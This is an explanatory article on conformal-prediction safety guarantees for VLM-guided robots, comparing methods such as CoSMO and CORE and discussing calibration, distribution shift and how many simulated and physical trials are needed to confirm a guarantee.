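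A small calibration set makes the margin larger. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 rooms to retrain the detector and 200 to calibrate it, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 rooms for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%. With so few calibration rooms, 99% confidence requires using the 94th of the 100 ranked scores, which is close to the worst.

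### From boxes to labels

Keeping the same margin around every object prevents collisions, but it doesn't keep the robot farther from a person than from a chair. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrate the robot's estimates of what the objects are. Their simulated robot must stay at least 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees. It divides the ground into cells and stores a probability for each possible label in each cell.

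These probabilities are unreliable, so the researchers again compute one worst error per environment:

$$s_i=\max_{\text{paths, times, cells}}\big(1-p_t(\text{true label of the cell})\big).$$

A label stays in a cell's set of possible labels if its probability is at least $1-\hat s$, where $\hat s$ is the conformal threshold. Suppose a person is standing partly behind a tree, and the map gives the cell a probability of 0.70 for a tree, 0.20 for a person and 0.08 for free space. If $1-\hat s$ is 0.05, all three labels stay in the set. The planner uses the largest distance any of them requires, so the robot stays 4 metres away, although the most likely label, tree, requires only half a metre.

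If these distances leave no path to the goal, the robot explores. It moves towards a cell with several possible labels, while keeping the required distances, and takes more images until it can rule some labels out. Exploration made up 19% of the robot's path with a 95% target and 11% with an 85% target.

The researchers calibrated on 50 environments and tested on 61 new ones. They compared their method with uncalibrated sets, which treat the map's probabilities as correct, and with a planner that uses only the most likely label.

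| Method | Target | True label in every set | Mission completed safely | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
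| Most likely label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The calibrated sets came close to their targets, and the small shortfall at 95% could be due to chance. The robot completed its mission more often than its map was fully correct, because a mislabeled cell does no harm if the robot never goes near it.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The sensor covers all directions, and its range is at least the largest required distance.
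- Every object within range produces a reading, since the robot treats cells without one as free.
- The list of labels is fixed, and nothing in the scene moves.
- The robot knows its own position, and exploration eventually reduces the uncertainty enough to find a path.

The camera in the experiments covered only 90 degrees, which violates the assumption about the sensor, although the researchers observed no failures from this. They also used ten paths per environment to approximate the worst case over all paths.

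In a demonstration, a physical robot drove among people, cars, motorcycles and a tree with targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. Its path lengthened only from 24.4 to 25.8 metres as the target rose. But the robot used the calibration from simulation, which contained no motorcycles, and 50 environments are too few for a 99% target because the rule would require the 51st smallest of 50 scores. An average guarantee of 99% requires at least 99 environments, and one that holds with 90% confidence for the particular calibration set used requires 230.

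### What the robot does with the set

A set that probably contains the true label makes the robot safe only if the robot uses the set cautiously. Sundarsingh and colleagues plan for the most demanding label in the set, so if the set contains the true label, the robot keeps at least the required distance.

Other systems choose the most promising member of the set instead. In *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches for an object in an unfamiliar building while a VLM scores its possible moves. *CPNav* calibrates on 500 episodes, using the lowest score along a good path to the object. It guarantees that the robot won't discard such a path, with a probability of at least 70% in simulation and 55% on the physical robot. This helps the robot find the object, but it isn't a safety guarantee, because the robot may take a different path.

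*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies the idea to driving, using a set of paths that contains at least one safe path with a chosen probability. If the paths are similar, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted collision risk, and if they differ widely, a human decides. *SafePath* concludes that the selected path is safe with the same probability, but this follows only if similar paths are equally safe or the risk prediction always picks a safe one. Similar paths can differ in safety. For example, one of two paths 20 centimetres apart can cross the edge of a wet floor while the other misses it.

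### Labels the robot learns during the run

A robot in an unseen environment will meet objects that are not on its list of labels. Adding a label to a map like that of Sundarsingh and colleagues upsets the calibration, because the probabilities in each cell must add up to one. Suppose a cell has 0.6 for a tree and 0.4 for a person, and a label needs at least 0.3 to stay in the set. If "statue" is added and fits the image as well as "tree" does, the probabilities become 0.375 for the tree, 0.375 for the statue and 0.25 for the person, so the person drops out of the set even though the image has not changed.

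*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a VLM computes for both images and words. The embedding of an image of a cat should lie close to the embedding of the word "cat". Adding the label "statue" creates one more distance and leaves the others unchanged. In a test where the number of labels grew from one to four, coverage with probability-based scores fell from 100% to 0%, while CoSMO's stayed near its 90% target.

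CoSMO starts with an empty list. An expert, which can be a larger AI model or a person, later supplies the true label of each nearby object and the distance the robot has to keep from it. The robot adds new labels to its list and checks whether its threshold would have covered the true ones. It then adjusts a working error rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate of 10%, the step size $\gamma$ is 0.05, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the threshold would have missed any nearby label and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which makes the sets larger, and each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005. These changes balance when one check in ten is a miss.

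The long-run error rate on these checks therefore approaches 10% no matter how the environment changes. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 10%, the observed rate is within $19/T$ of the target after $T$ checks. This bound is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 checks but 19 points after 100, so it is of little use for a short run.

The bound is also an average over time, so all the misses could come in one burst beside the same hazard. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to adaptive methods in general, because they don't ensure safety at each point in time.

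Late labels weaken the guarantee further because the robot adjusts its threshold for the place it was in earlier. If the distribution of errors can shift by up to $\Delta$ per step and labels arrive $\tau$ steps late, the limit on the average risk rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\tau\Delta+2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ allows for dependence between successive steps. With a delay of ten steps and a shift of one percentage point per step, the limit rises from 10% to 20% even if $\epsilon$ is zero. In simulation, however, delays of up to 100 steps made almost no difference to safety.

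### Fewer violations, but few successes

Wang and colleagues tested CoSMO in 2,195 simulated episodes in which a robot had to find a series of objects in an unfamiliar building. An episode ended if the robot had a semantic collision, meaning that it came closer to an object than the object's label allows.

| Method | Semantic collisions | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 25.5% | 11.3% |
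| VLM's most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Largest distance around every obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CoSMO, list starts empty | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO, full list from the start | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CoSMO, object detector as the expert | 10.5% | 16.5% |

CoSMO reduced semantic collisions from 25.5% to 9.8%, but using the VLM's most likely label without conformal prediction already reduced them to 13.1%. Adding calibration produced the rest of the drop but lowered success from 18.4% to 13.8%. Keeping the largest distance from everything was slightly safer than CoSMO but lowered success further.

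Every method had a low success rate. CoSMO's robot got stuck in about 44% of a subset of 330 episodes, partly because the enlarged obstacles blocked narrow passages in homes. In a comparison of two buildings, CoSMO's success rate was 0.5 percentage points below that of the most-likely-label method in the more open building and 4.5 points below it in the more cramped one.

The hazards in these episodes were also fairly mild. The robot had to keep 0.5 metres from tables, 0.4 from cabinets and chests of drawers, 0.3 from showers and 0.2 from televisions. The episodes show that the method can enforce different distances for different objects, but they don't test it on warning signs or barriers.

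A four-legged robot also completed 30 trials in two indoor scenes, where it searched for a chair among objects such as toys, comic books and superhero figures. The VLM's most likely label was right 58% of the time, whereas CoSMO's sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time. Yet the robot had a semantic collision in 5 of the 30 trials and succeeded in 14.

These figures are compatible because the 90.73% refers to labels over the course of the runs, while the 16.67% refers to whole trials. If a trial contained 20 independent checks, each with a 9.27% chance of a missing label, about 86% of trials would have at least one missing label. Most missing labels would do no harm, because the robot might not go near the object or another label in the set might require the same distance. In the experiments of Sundarsingh and colleagues, both rates refer to whole environments. Under their assumptions,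 a mission can fail only if some label is wrong, so the mission rate can't be worse than the map rate, but this relation doesn't hold for CoSMO.

The true label can also enter the set when the robot is already too close to the object. Suppose the robot has mistaken a cat for a toy and is 0.3 metres away when the label "cat", which requires a distance of 0.5 metres, enters the set. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the robot is outside every enlarged obstacle at each step.

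CoSMO's guarantee does not cover a type of hazard until the expert has named it, because a set can contain only known labels. If no known label fits, the set is empty and the robot avoids only the object itself. Wang and colleagues show that using the largest distance whenever a set is empty would extend the guarantee to those cases. The guarantee would still not cover an unknown hazard that resembles something harmless, such as a wet-floor sign that the VLM's embedding places near "chair". In their simulations, at most 6.5% of semantic collisions happened before the label was known, but there were only five types of hazard to learn and the expert was always right.

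### What each approach has to know beforehand

| Approach | Needed beforehand | What the probability refers to | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | A lower bound on the detection rate, and a start with no undetected hazard nearby | Entering a hazard during a run | Contexts in which the detection rate is wrong |
| Dixit and colleagues | Similar rooms with the true position of every object | Visible objects staying inside the enlarged boxes throughout a room | Rules about anything except collisions |
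| Sundarsingh and colleagues | Similar environments with true labels, and a fixed list of labels and distances | The true label being in every observed cell's set throughout a run | Labels missing from the list, and objects without a sensor reading |
| Wang and colleagues | An expert who will supply labels and distances during the run | The average share of steps at which the robot is too close to something | Labels the expert has not yet supplied |

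Unlike CORE's certificate, the methods that calibrate on whole environments don't need misses to be independent. If a detector never recognises a certain kind of chair, every calibration room with such a chair gets a bad score, and the threshold reflects those scores.

Conformal prediction can't turn a high miss rate into a useful margin. If a detector misses a chair completely, the software has to enlarge another box to cover it, which gives the room a very large score. If the margin is set at the 357th smallest of 400 room scores, it becomes impractical once more than 43 rooms have such scores. CORE's VLM gets about 15% of unsafe predicates wrong. If we scored each building by the VLM's worst answer across 2,000 viewpoints, practically every building would fail.

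A workable score for CORE would have to cover the robot's whole approach to a hazard and count the hazard as missed only if it is still unmarked when the robot reaches it. That seems feasible. At 4.37 seconds per answer, one graphics card would take about 40 days to produce one answer for each of 2,000 viewpoints in each of 400 buildings. Having people mark the correct unsafe regions in those buildings would cost more.

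None of these guarantees covers rules that nobody anticipated. Suppose someone has stretched string across a doorway because the floor behind it is freshly painted. If the list has no label for string or wet paint, annotators will mark that floor as free space, and the robot can drive through the paint even if all its label sets are correct. A row of cones causes a similar problem even if "cone" is on the list, because the closed floor between the cones is still labeled as floor. The robot could keep a fixed distance from every cone, but it would then avoid scattered cones too.

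CORE's prompt describes barriers in general terms, so its VLM might recognise the string as one, which is an advantage in behaviour. But the researchers measured the 85% detection rate on images for which they already knew the right rules, so it doesn't show how often the VLM recognises string across a doorway.

### From homes to a hospital

Suppose a company calibrates a robot in 400 homes and then sends it to a hospital. Anyone could pick out the hospital from the 401 shuffled floor plans, so the buildings are not exchangeable. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the hospital, where coverage might be 85% or 40%.

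In the hospital, corridors are longer, the lighting is different, and the mix of objects changes. The change in mix matters even if each object looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) stresses that practitioners easily overlook this kind of change. If people on crutches are rare in the calibration homes, they hardly affect the threshold, even if the detector often misjudges them, but the hospital may have many of them.

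The size of the drop varies greatly. Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the number and positions of the trees in their environments and simulated dusk and dawn instead of midday. These changes, the trees more than the light, reduced the share of environments with fully correct label sets from 90.2% to 80.3%, against a target of 90%, and the share of safe missions from 96.7% to 93.4%.

Feliren and colleagues calibrated in one group of buildings and tested in another. The share of routes with the correct action in every set missed the target in five of six conditions. When they drew calibration and test routes from the same group, the share was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. Both groups consisted of ordinary indoor scans, so the gap could well be larger when a robot calibrated in homes is used in a hospital.

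*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for kidney disease predictions fell from 97% to about 22% in a different patient population, against a target of 90%. Some models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so small prediction sets did not indicate reliability. A robot with this problem would not explore, because it explores only when several possible labels leave no path to the goal.

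Calibration can also go out of date in the original homes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot among the reasons a conformal guarantee may stop holding.

The most direct remedy is to calibrate in other hospitals. The hospital where the robot will work can still be new to it, but the company has to know in advance what kind of building it will be. The company also needs many separate hospitals, because 400 rooms in one hospital share the same signs, floors and lighting and provide little information about how hospitals differ.

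Robust conformal prediction instead raises the threshold to cover any shift up to a stated size. Suppose the probability of any range of error scores differs by at most 10 percentage points between homes and hospitals. To guarantee 85% in hospitals, the company needs 95% in homes, so it uses the 381st of the 400 scores instead of the 341st. If the difference could be 15 points, it would need 100% in homes, and no threshold would be enough. The calculation is easy, but the company can't learn from home data how large the shift will be.

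Rahaman and colleagues reduce the shift the threshold has to cover. They train a model to generate artificial calibration data for different conditions, such as levels of traffic, and the robot measures the current condition and uses the matching data. This should work for a crowded corridor if the training data included crowded corridors, but it wouldn't help with a hazard that exists only in hospitals.

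Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that exchangeability is hard to verify and that most remedies require some knowledge of the coming shift. They show how to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled data. A robot could collect such data during a supervised first day in the hospital, before anyone relies on the 85% guarantee. CoSMO would also adapt to the hospital, but it would need an expert to label what the robot encounters, and it corrects errors only after making them.

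## Testing the guarantees in simulation and on physical robots

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in 60 simulated runs and 30 runs on a physical robot, and they describe the simulated results as empirical validation of the 90% guarantee. The runs are strong evidence that CORE prevents violations that simpler filters allow, but they are too few and too similar to each other to confirm the 90% guarantee.

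### Sixty simulated runs

The simulations ran in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's photorealistic physics simulator, with four tasks each in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. The robot attempted each of the twelve tasks five times from random starting positions. In six tasks, the researchers placed the goal so that the nominal controller would head into a violation, such as driving through a row of cones or coming within a metre of a working forklift. In the other six, the controller's own route was safe, and the filter only had to let the robot finish. These safe tasks matter because a robot that never moved would pass every unsafe one. Their routes included a narrow aisle and a hospital waiting area.

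| Method | Safe tasks passed | Unsafe tasks passed | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 95.0% |
| No online context | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 55.0% |
| Geometric | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 50.0% |

All four methods use the same filter, so differences in their results come from the rules the filter enforces. The oracle is CORE with the correct rules supplied in words before the run, so comparing the two shows how much performance CORE loses by having the VLM work out the rules. The oracle still has to find the objects and place the regions on the map. Its one failure was a grounding error on an unsafe task, so even correct rules don't always keep the robot safe.

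In the method without online context, a language model writes the rules beforehand, so comparing against this method shows how much looking at the scene helps. Wrong or missing rules caused 26 of its 27 failures. The geometric filter avoids only physical obstacles, so its score of zero confirms that the unsafe tasks require context.

The gap between 28 and 5 prevented violations is far too large to be chance. CORE and the oracle differ by only one run in each half of the test. Ravichandran and colleagues write that CORE "rivals" the oracle. That describes the scores fairly, but an approximate 95% interval for the difference on unsafe tasks runs from 11 percentage points in CORE's favour to 18 in the oracle's.

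In both of CORE's violations, the VLM eventually supplied the correct rules, but too late to prevent them. One occurred in a run with the wet-floor sign, and the other occurred in a different task, since CORE passed the other four wet-floor runs.

### Thirty runs on Spot

The researchers then ran CORE on Spot in a laboratory with people, desks, hazard signs and a barrier of cones. They tested three safe and three unsafe tasks, again running each five times. CORE passed 13 of 15 runs in each group, or 86.6% overall. The geometric filter passed all 15 safe runs and none of the unsafe ones. It was the only other method they tried on Spot, so the physical runs don't show how much of CORE's advantage came from reasoning during the run and how much a good set of general rules would have provided.

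In one of CORE's four failures, the VLM wrote an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. The other three were grounding errors, caused by misplaced regions and misdetected objects. Both violations on Spot were therefore grounding errors, whereas the two in simulation came from the VLM. (The paper reports context errors in 3.9% of runs and grounding errors in 9.0%. These percentages don't correspond to whole runs out of 30, but its written account implies one and three.)

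The likeliest reason for this change is depth, which CORE has to estimate on Spot from noisy, sparse readings.

Spot's view is also narrower than the simulated robot's. From the camera settings in the paper, we calculate a horizontal field of view of about 85 degrees in simulation and 60 degrees on Spot. At a distance of 3 metres, the simulated image covers a strip 5.5 metres wide, and Spot's image covers only 3.5 metres. A four-metre row of cones would fit in the simulated image but not in Spot's, so Spot would mark only part of the barrier from an image taken at that distance. The researchers don't report whether this contributed to any failure.

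The drop from 95.0% in simulation to 86.6% on hardware is weak evidence by itself that the true success rate is lower on hardware. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 16% of the time. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to hardware.

The grounding errors matter more for the guarantee than the drop does. Ravichandran and colleagues calibrated the detection function on the VLM's written predicates for still images, which leaves out segmentation and depth. But a robot is protected only if the hazard is also placed correctly on the map. If grounding succeeded 90% of the time, the assumed detection rate of 75% would fall to 67.5%, and the chance of missing a hazard on both of two independent looks would rise from 6.3% to 10.6%, above the 10% limit.

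### Whether the runs confirm the 90% guarantee

In simulation, the relevant result is that 28 of 30 unsafe runs (93.3%) ended without a violation, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 99%. On Spot, 13 of 15 unsafe runs ended without a violation, with an interval of about 60% to 98%. The true rate could easily be above or below 90% in both cases. A robot that stayed safe in only 85% of such runs would still do at least as well as CORE did in simulation about 15% of the time. The Spot result doesn't refute the guarantee, because a robot that is exactly 90% safe would have two or more violations in 15 runs about 45% of the time.

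Confirming the guarantee means showing that the violation rate is below 10%. The number of independent runs this takes, at 95% confidence, depends on how many violations occur:

| Violations | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |

CORE had two violations in 30 runs. Showing that the violation rate is below 10% with only two violations would take about twice as many runs. Adding the 30 safe tasks would still leave the total one run short, and those tasks hardly test the guarantee because the controller wasn't heading for a hazard. If violations kept occurring at one in 15 runs, it would take about 240 runs to show this.

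A team planning a test of 61 runs should also calculate how likely a robot that meets the guarantee is to pass. The certificate bounded the violation rate at 2.6% with three looks and 7.1% with two. A robot with a true violation rate of 2.6% would pass, with at most two violations in 61 runs, about 79% of the time. A robot with a true rate of 7.1% would pass only 18% of the time, even though it also meets the guarantee.

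The team also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 29 runs, extends to 46 if they don't all succeed, and then to 61 if there are still too many violations. Each row of the table limits the chance of wrongly passing a robot with a 10% violation rate to 5%, but with three attempts to pass, that chance rises to 9%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) warns against this kind of extension when comparing two robot controllers, and offers a test that allows for repeated checks. The test needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier tests of the same kind.

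### Five repeats of six tasks

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, but CORE's 30 unsafe runs were five repeats of six tasks. A new starting position changes the robot's view but not the sign or the floor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation.

We can estimate how much this matters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task, then 30 runs in groups of five are worth about

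$$\frac{30}{1+4\rho}$$

independent runs. With $\rho=0.3$ that is about 14, and if all five repeats always end the same way, it is six. CORE's violations fell in two different tasks, so the repeats didn't always end the same way, but two violations are not enough to estimate $\rho$.

The certificate is also meant to hold across environments, but the number of environments tested limits the evidence for that claim. If a robot stayed safe in six environments drawn independently at random, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it is safe in at least 61% of environments. With three environments, the figure is 37%. CORE's simulated tests used three environments, which the researchers chose rather than drew at random.

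*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends testing a robot on 93 different objects to estimate within ten percentage points how well it handles unfamiliar ones. More attempts with the same few objects don't help. A comparable test of CORE would need dozens of buildings, even if the robot made only one run in each.

The tests also can't show how well the guarantee transfers to a new building, because the detection rate came from images of the same settings as the runs.

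CORE's tests are fairly well documented by the standards of robotics. Of the 89 papers with physical experiments that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers, 19 never state how many trials they ran. Among those that give a number for each task or condition, ten is the most common. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a set of simulated tests for robots, calculates that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±19 percentage points when the success rate is near 90%, and recommends at least 100 trials for claims about a single task. CORE's tests used only five trials per task. Its four successes in five runs with the wet-floor sign are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

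### Choosing scenarios for different purposes

Engineers test robots to find failures, to compare methods or to estimate how often a robot will fail in use. Each purpose calls for different scenarios.

A tester looking for failures should try the conditions most likely to cause them, however rare those conditions are. For CORE, these might include an L-shaped row of cones, a barrier made of a cone and a barrel, a sign around a corner, or string across a doorway. Even one failure is informative because engineers can investigate its cause, whereas a success mainly rules out one suspected weakness. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the conditions in which a system fails.

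Finding and fixing a few faults that often cause failures can improve a robot's safety more than finding and fixing many that rarely do. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

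A comparison should give every method the same tasks, preferably from the same starting positions, and use tasks on which the methods are likely to differ. CORE's unsafe tasks are well suited to this. If the goals had been placed at random, most runs would have involved no contextual hazard, and the geometric filter would have looked nearly as good as CORE.

The comparison is more informative when each task has a closely matched safe version. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' tests of a robot arm include safe variants that remove the hazard, for example by replacing the coffee cup with a cube. If the arm also detours around the laptop when carrying the cube, it isn't responding to the danger of a spill. CORE's safe tasks use other routes, so they show whether CORE obstructs ordinary driving but not whether it responds to the particular feature that makes a scene dangerous.

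The number of runs needed to compare two methods depends on how much their results differ. *Physical AI* reports that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent runs per method. CORE and the method without online context were 77 percentage points apart on unsafe tasks, so distinguishing them takes far fewer. Grading each run, rather than recording only success or failure, can also reduce the number needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for graded scores that needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard tests with a fixed number of runs. For CORE, a suitable grade might be the robot's smallest distance from the hazard. In the forklift task, a robot that stops 1.05 metres away and one that stops 3 metres away both pass, but the second leaves more room for error. Such a grade is useful for comparing filters, but the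 90% guarantee concerns violations, so testing it still requires counting them.

### Why success on hard goals is not a deployment rate

Estimating a failure rate in use requires scenarios that occur as often in the test as they will in the robot's work. Zhao and colleagues write the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario as

$$\theta=\int_D \mathbf 1\{x \text{ causes a failure}\}\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

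where $D$ contains all the scenarios the robot may meet and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$, the operational profile, describes how often each occurs. The formula adds up the share of the robot's work that ends in failure. A test of hand-picked scenarios supplies information about which ones cause failures, but none about the profile.

CORE's overall score of 95.0% comes from a test in which half the runs had a hazardous goal. Suppose that in a real warehouse this is true of one trip in 50. If the rates from the simulated tasks carry over, the results look like this:

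| Outcome | CORE | Geometric filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a violation | 0.13% | 2.0% |
| Safe trips that the filter blocks | 3.3% | 0% |
| Successful trips | 96.6% | 98.0% |

The geometric filter now has the higher overall score, although it allows a violation on every hazardous trip. Neither total is a good summary, because driving over a wet floor and stopping for a phantom obstacle have different consequences. The 3.3% also comes from a single blocked run out of 30. But the example shows that an overall score depends strongly on the mix of scenarios.

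The mix of hazards matters in the same way. Suppose a robot fails in one of every five encounters with a wet-floor sign and never with the other five hazards in CORE's tests. Its violation rate on the six unsafe tasks would be 3.3%, but in a hospital where wet floors were the only hazard, the rate would be 20%.

Deliberately hard scenarios can still contribute to an estimate if someone knows how often they occur in real use. In importance sampling, a tester makes rare hazards common in the test and then reduces the weight of each hazardous run to match how often hazards really occur. If hazards appear in half the test runs but only 2% of real trips, each hazardous run gets a weight of 0.04 and each ordinary run a weight of 1.96. The tester learns much more about rare hazards from the same number of runs, but a wrong estimate of their frequency makes the result wrong. Nobody knows that frequency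 for an unseen building, though a company could measure it in similar buildings.

The certificate avoids part of this problem by assuming that the robot drives straight at a hazard. The unsafe tasks nearly meet this assumption, so they are a reasonable test of what happens when a hazard is on the path. They would support a claim about hazards in general only if the six hazards were representative.

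### What a simulator can settle

A simulator lets a team send a robot towards a moving forklift or a person hundreds of times without endangering anyone. It also supplies the exact position of every object, so the team can separate errors in the rules from errors in the map. Simulation is therefore useful for finding software faults and comparing filters under identical conditions. For example, the phantom obstacle that blocked CORE in simulation revealed a weakness in how the map handles isolated depth errors.

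A failure rate measured in a simulator is specific to the simulated world. If every simulated wet-floor sign is clean, upright and well lit, a million runs won't show how often the VLM misses a dirty one lying on its side. More runs narrow the confidence interval around the simulated rate, but that rate may be far from the real one.

Simulation can underestimate a controller's performance as well as overestimate it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a robot arm's controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 physical ones. A developer who relied on the simulator would have rejected a controller that worked. Zhao and colleagues note that there is still no rigorous way to convert the quality of a simulation into a measurable safety risk, so a team needs at least some physical runs to measure the simulator's error.

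### Combining many simulated runs with few physical ones

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of physical tests to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, recreates each physical test in the simulator and measures how the two scores differ. With $n$ matched pairs and $N$ further simulated tests, the estimate of the robot's real average score is

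$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)+\frac1{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}F_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is the physical score in test $i$ and $F_i$ is the simulated one. The second term is the simulator's average, and the first corrects its bias. Suppose the robot averages 0.70 over all the simulated tests. In the matched tests, it averages 0.68 in simulation and 0.62 in reality. The correction is −0.06, so the estimate is 0.64.

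The researchers tested this on a robot arm trained on 200 demonstrations to put a toy tomato on a plate, and measured how well it handled other objects. They had about 120 physical objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. When they used only physical tests, on 60 objects, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding simulated tests of up to 700 objects reduced the width to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer physical tests than it would have taken to get an equally narrow interval without simulation.

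Each of the 60 physical scores was an average over five starting positions, for a total of 300 attempts. Badithela and colleagues counted the scores as 60 observations because they wanted to know how well the arm would handle new objects. Counting CORE's unsafe simulated runs the same way would give six observations, one per task.

The benefit depends on whether the simulator predicts which physical tests go badly. In the tomato experiment, the correlation between physical and simulated scores was 0.72. For a more general controller with a correlation of 0.59, SureSim reduced the number of physical tests needed by over 20%. When the researchers left out a starting position that was hard both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. Even with a good correlation, the interval stops shrinking after enough simulated tests, because the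 correction still depends on the same 60 physical tests.

This makes SureSim less promising for CORE than for the arm. When a simulator and reality have the same pass rate, the method helps only if the correlation between their pass-or-fail results exceeds 0.5. CORE's violations came from the VLM in simulation and from grounding on Spot, so its simulator would probably be poor at predicting which physical runs fail. Adding realistic depth noise might help. The researchers would also need to simulate the laboratory tasks, since a simulated warehouse does not match a physical laboratory.

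Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid the need for matched pairs by using Ville's inequality. To test whether a robot's success rate could be 90%, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets that the rate is lower. With one possible stake, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.9 after each failure and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 after each success. If the true rate is 90%, the expected factor is

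$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times1.9=1,$$

so the gambler's wealth is a supermartingale and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. If it does reach 20 euros, the tester rules out a success rate of 90%. Repeating this for every possible rate leaves an interval of rates that the tester can't rule out.

The simulators only help choose the stakes, and only physical runs change the gambler's wealth. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval still contains the true rate with the stated probability. The tester can also check the result after every run and stop at any time, which avoids the problem with extending a test from 29 runs to 46 and then 61. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were about 32% narrower than those of the comparison methods with at most 30 physical runs, but only about 10% narrower with at most ten.

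Both methods assume that the physical tests are independent samples from the conditions in which the robot will work. *X4Val* (2026), which trains a model on data from several settings to predict test results, shares this limit. Data from elsewhere can improve its predictions, but the tests used for the final estimate have to come from the place or population being estimated. A robot intended for hospitals would therefore need physical runs in a sample of hospitals, because 30 more runs in the same laboratory would mainly improve the estimate for that laboratory.
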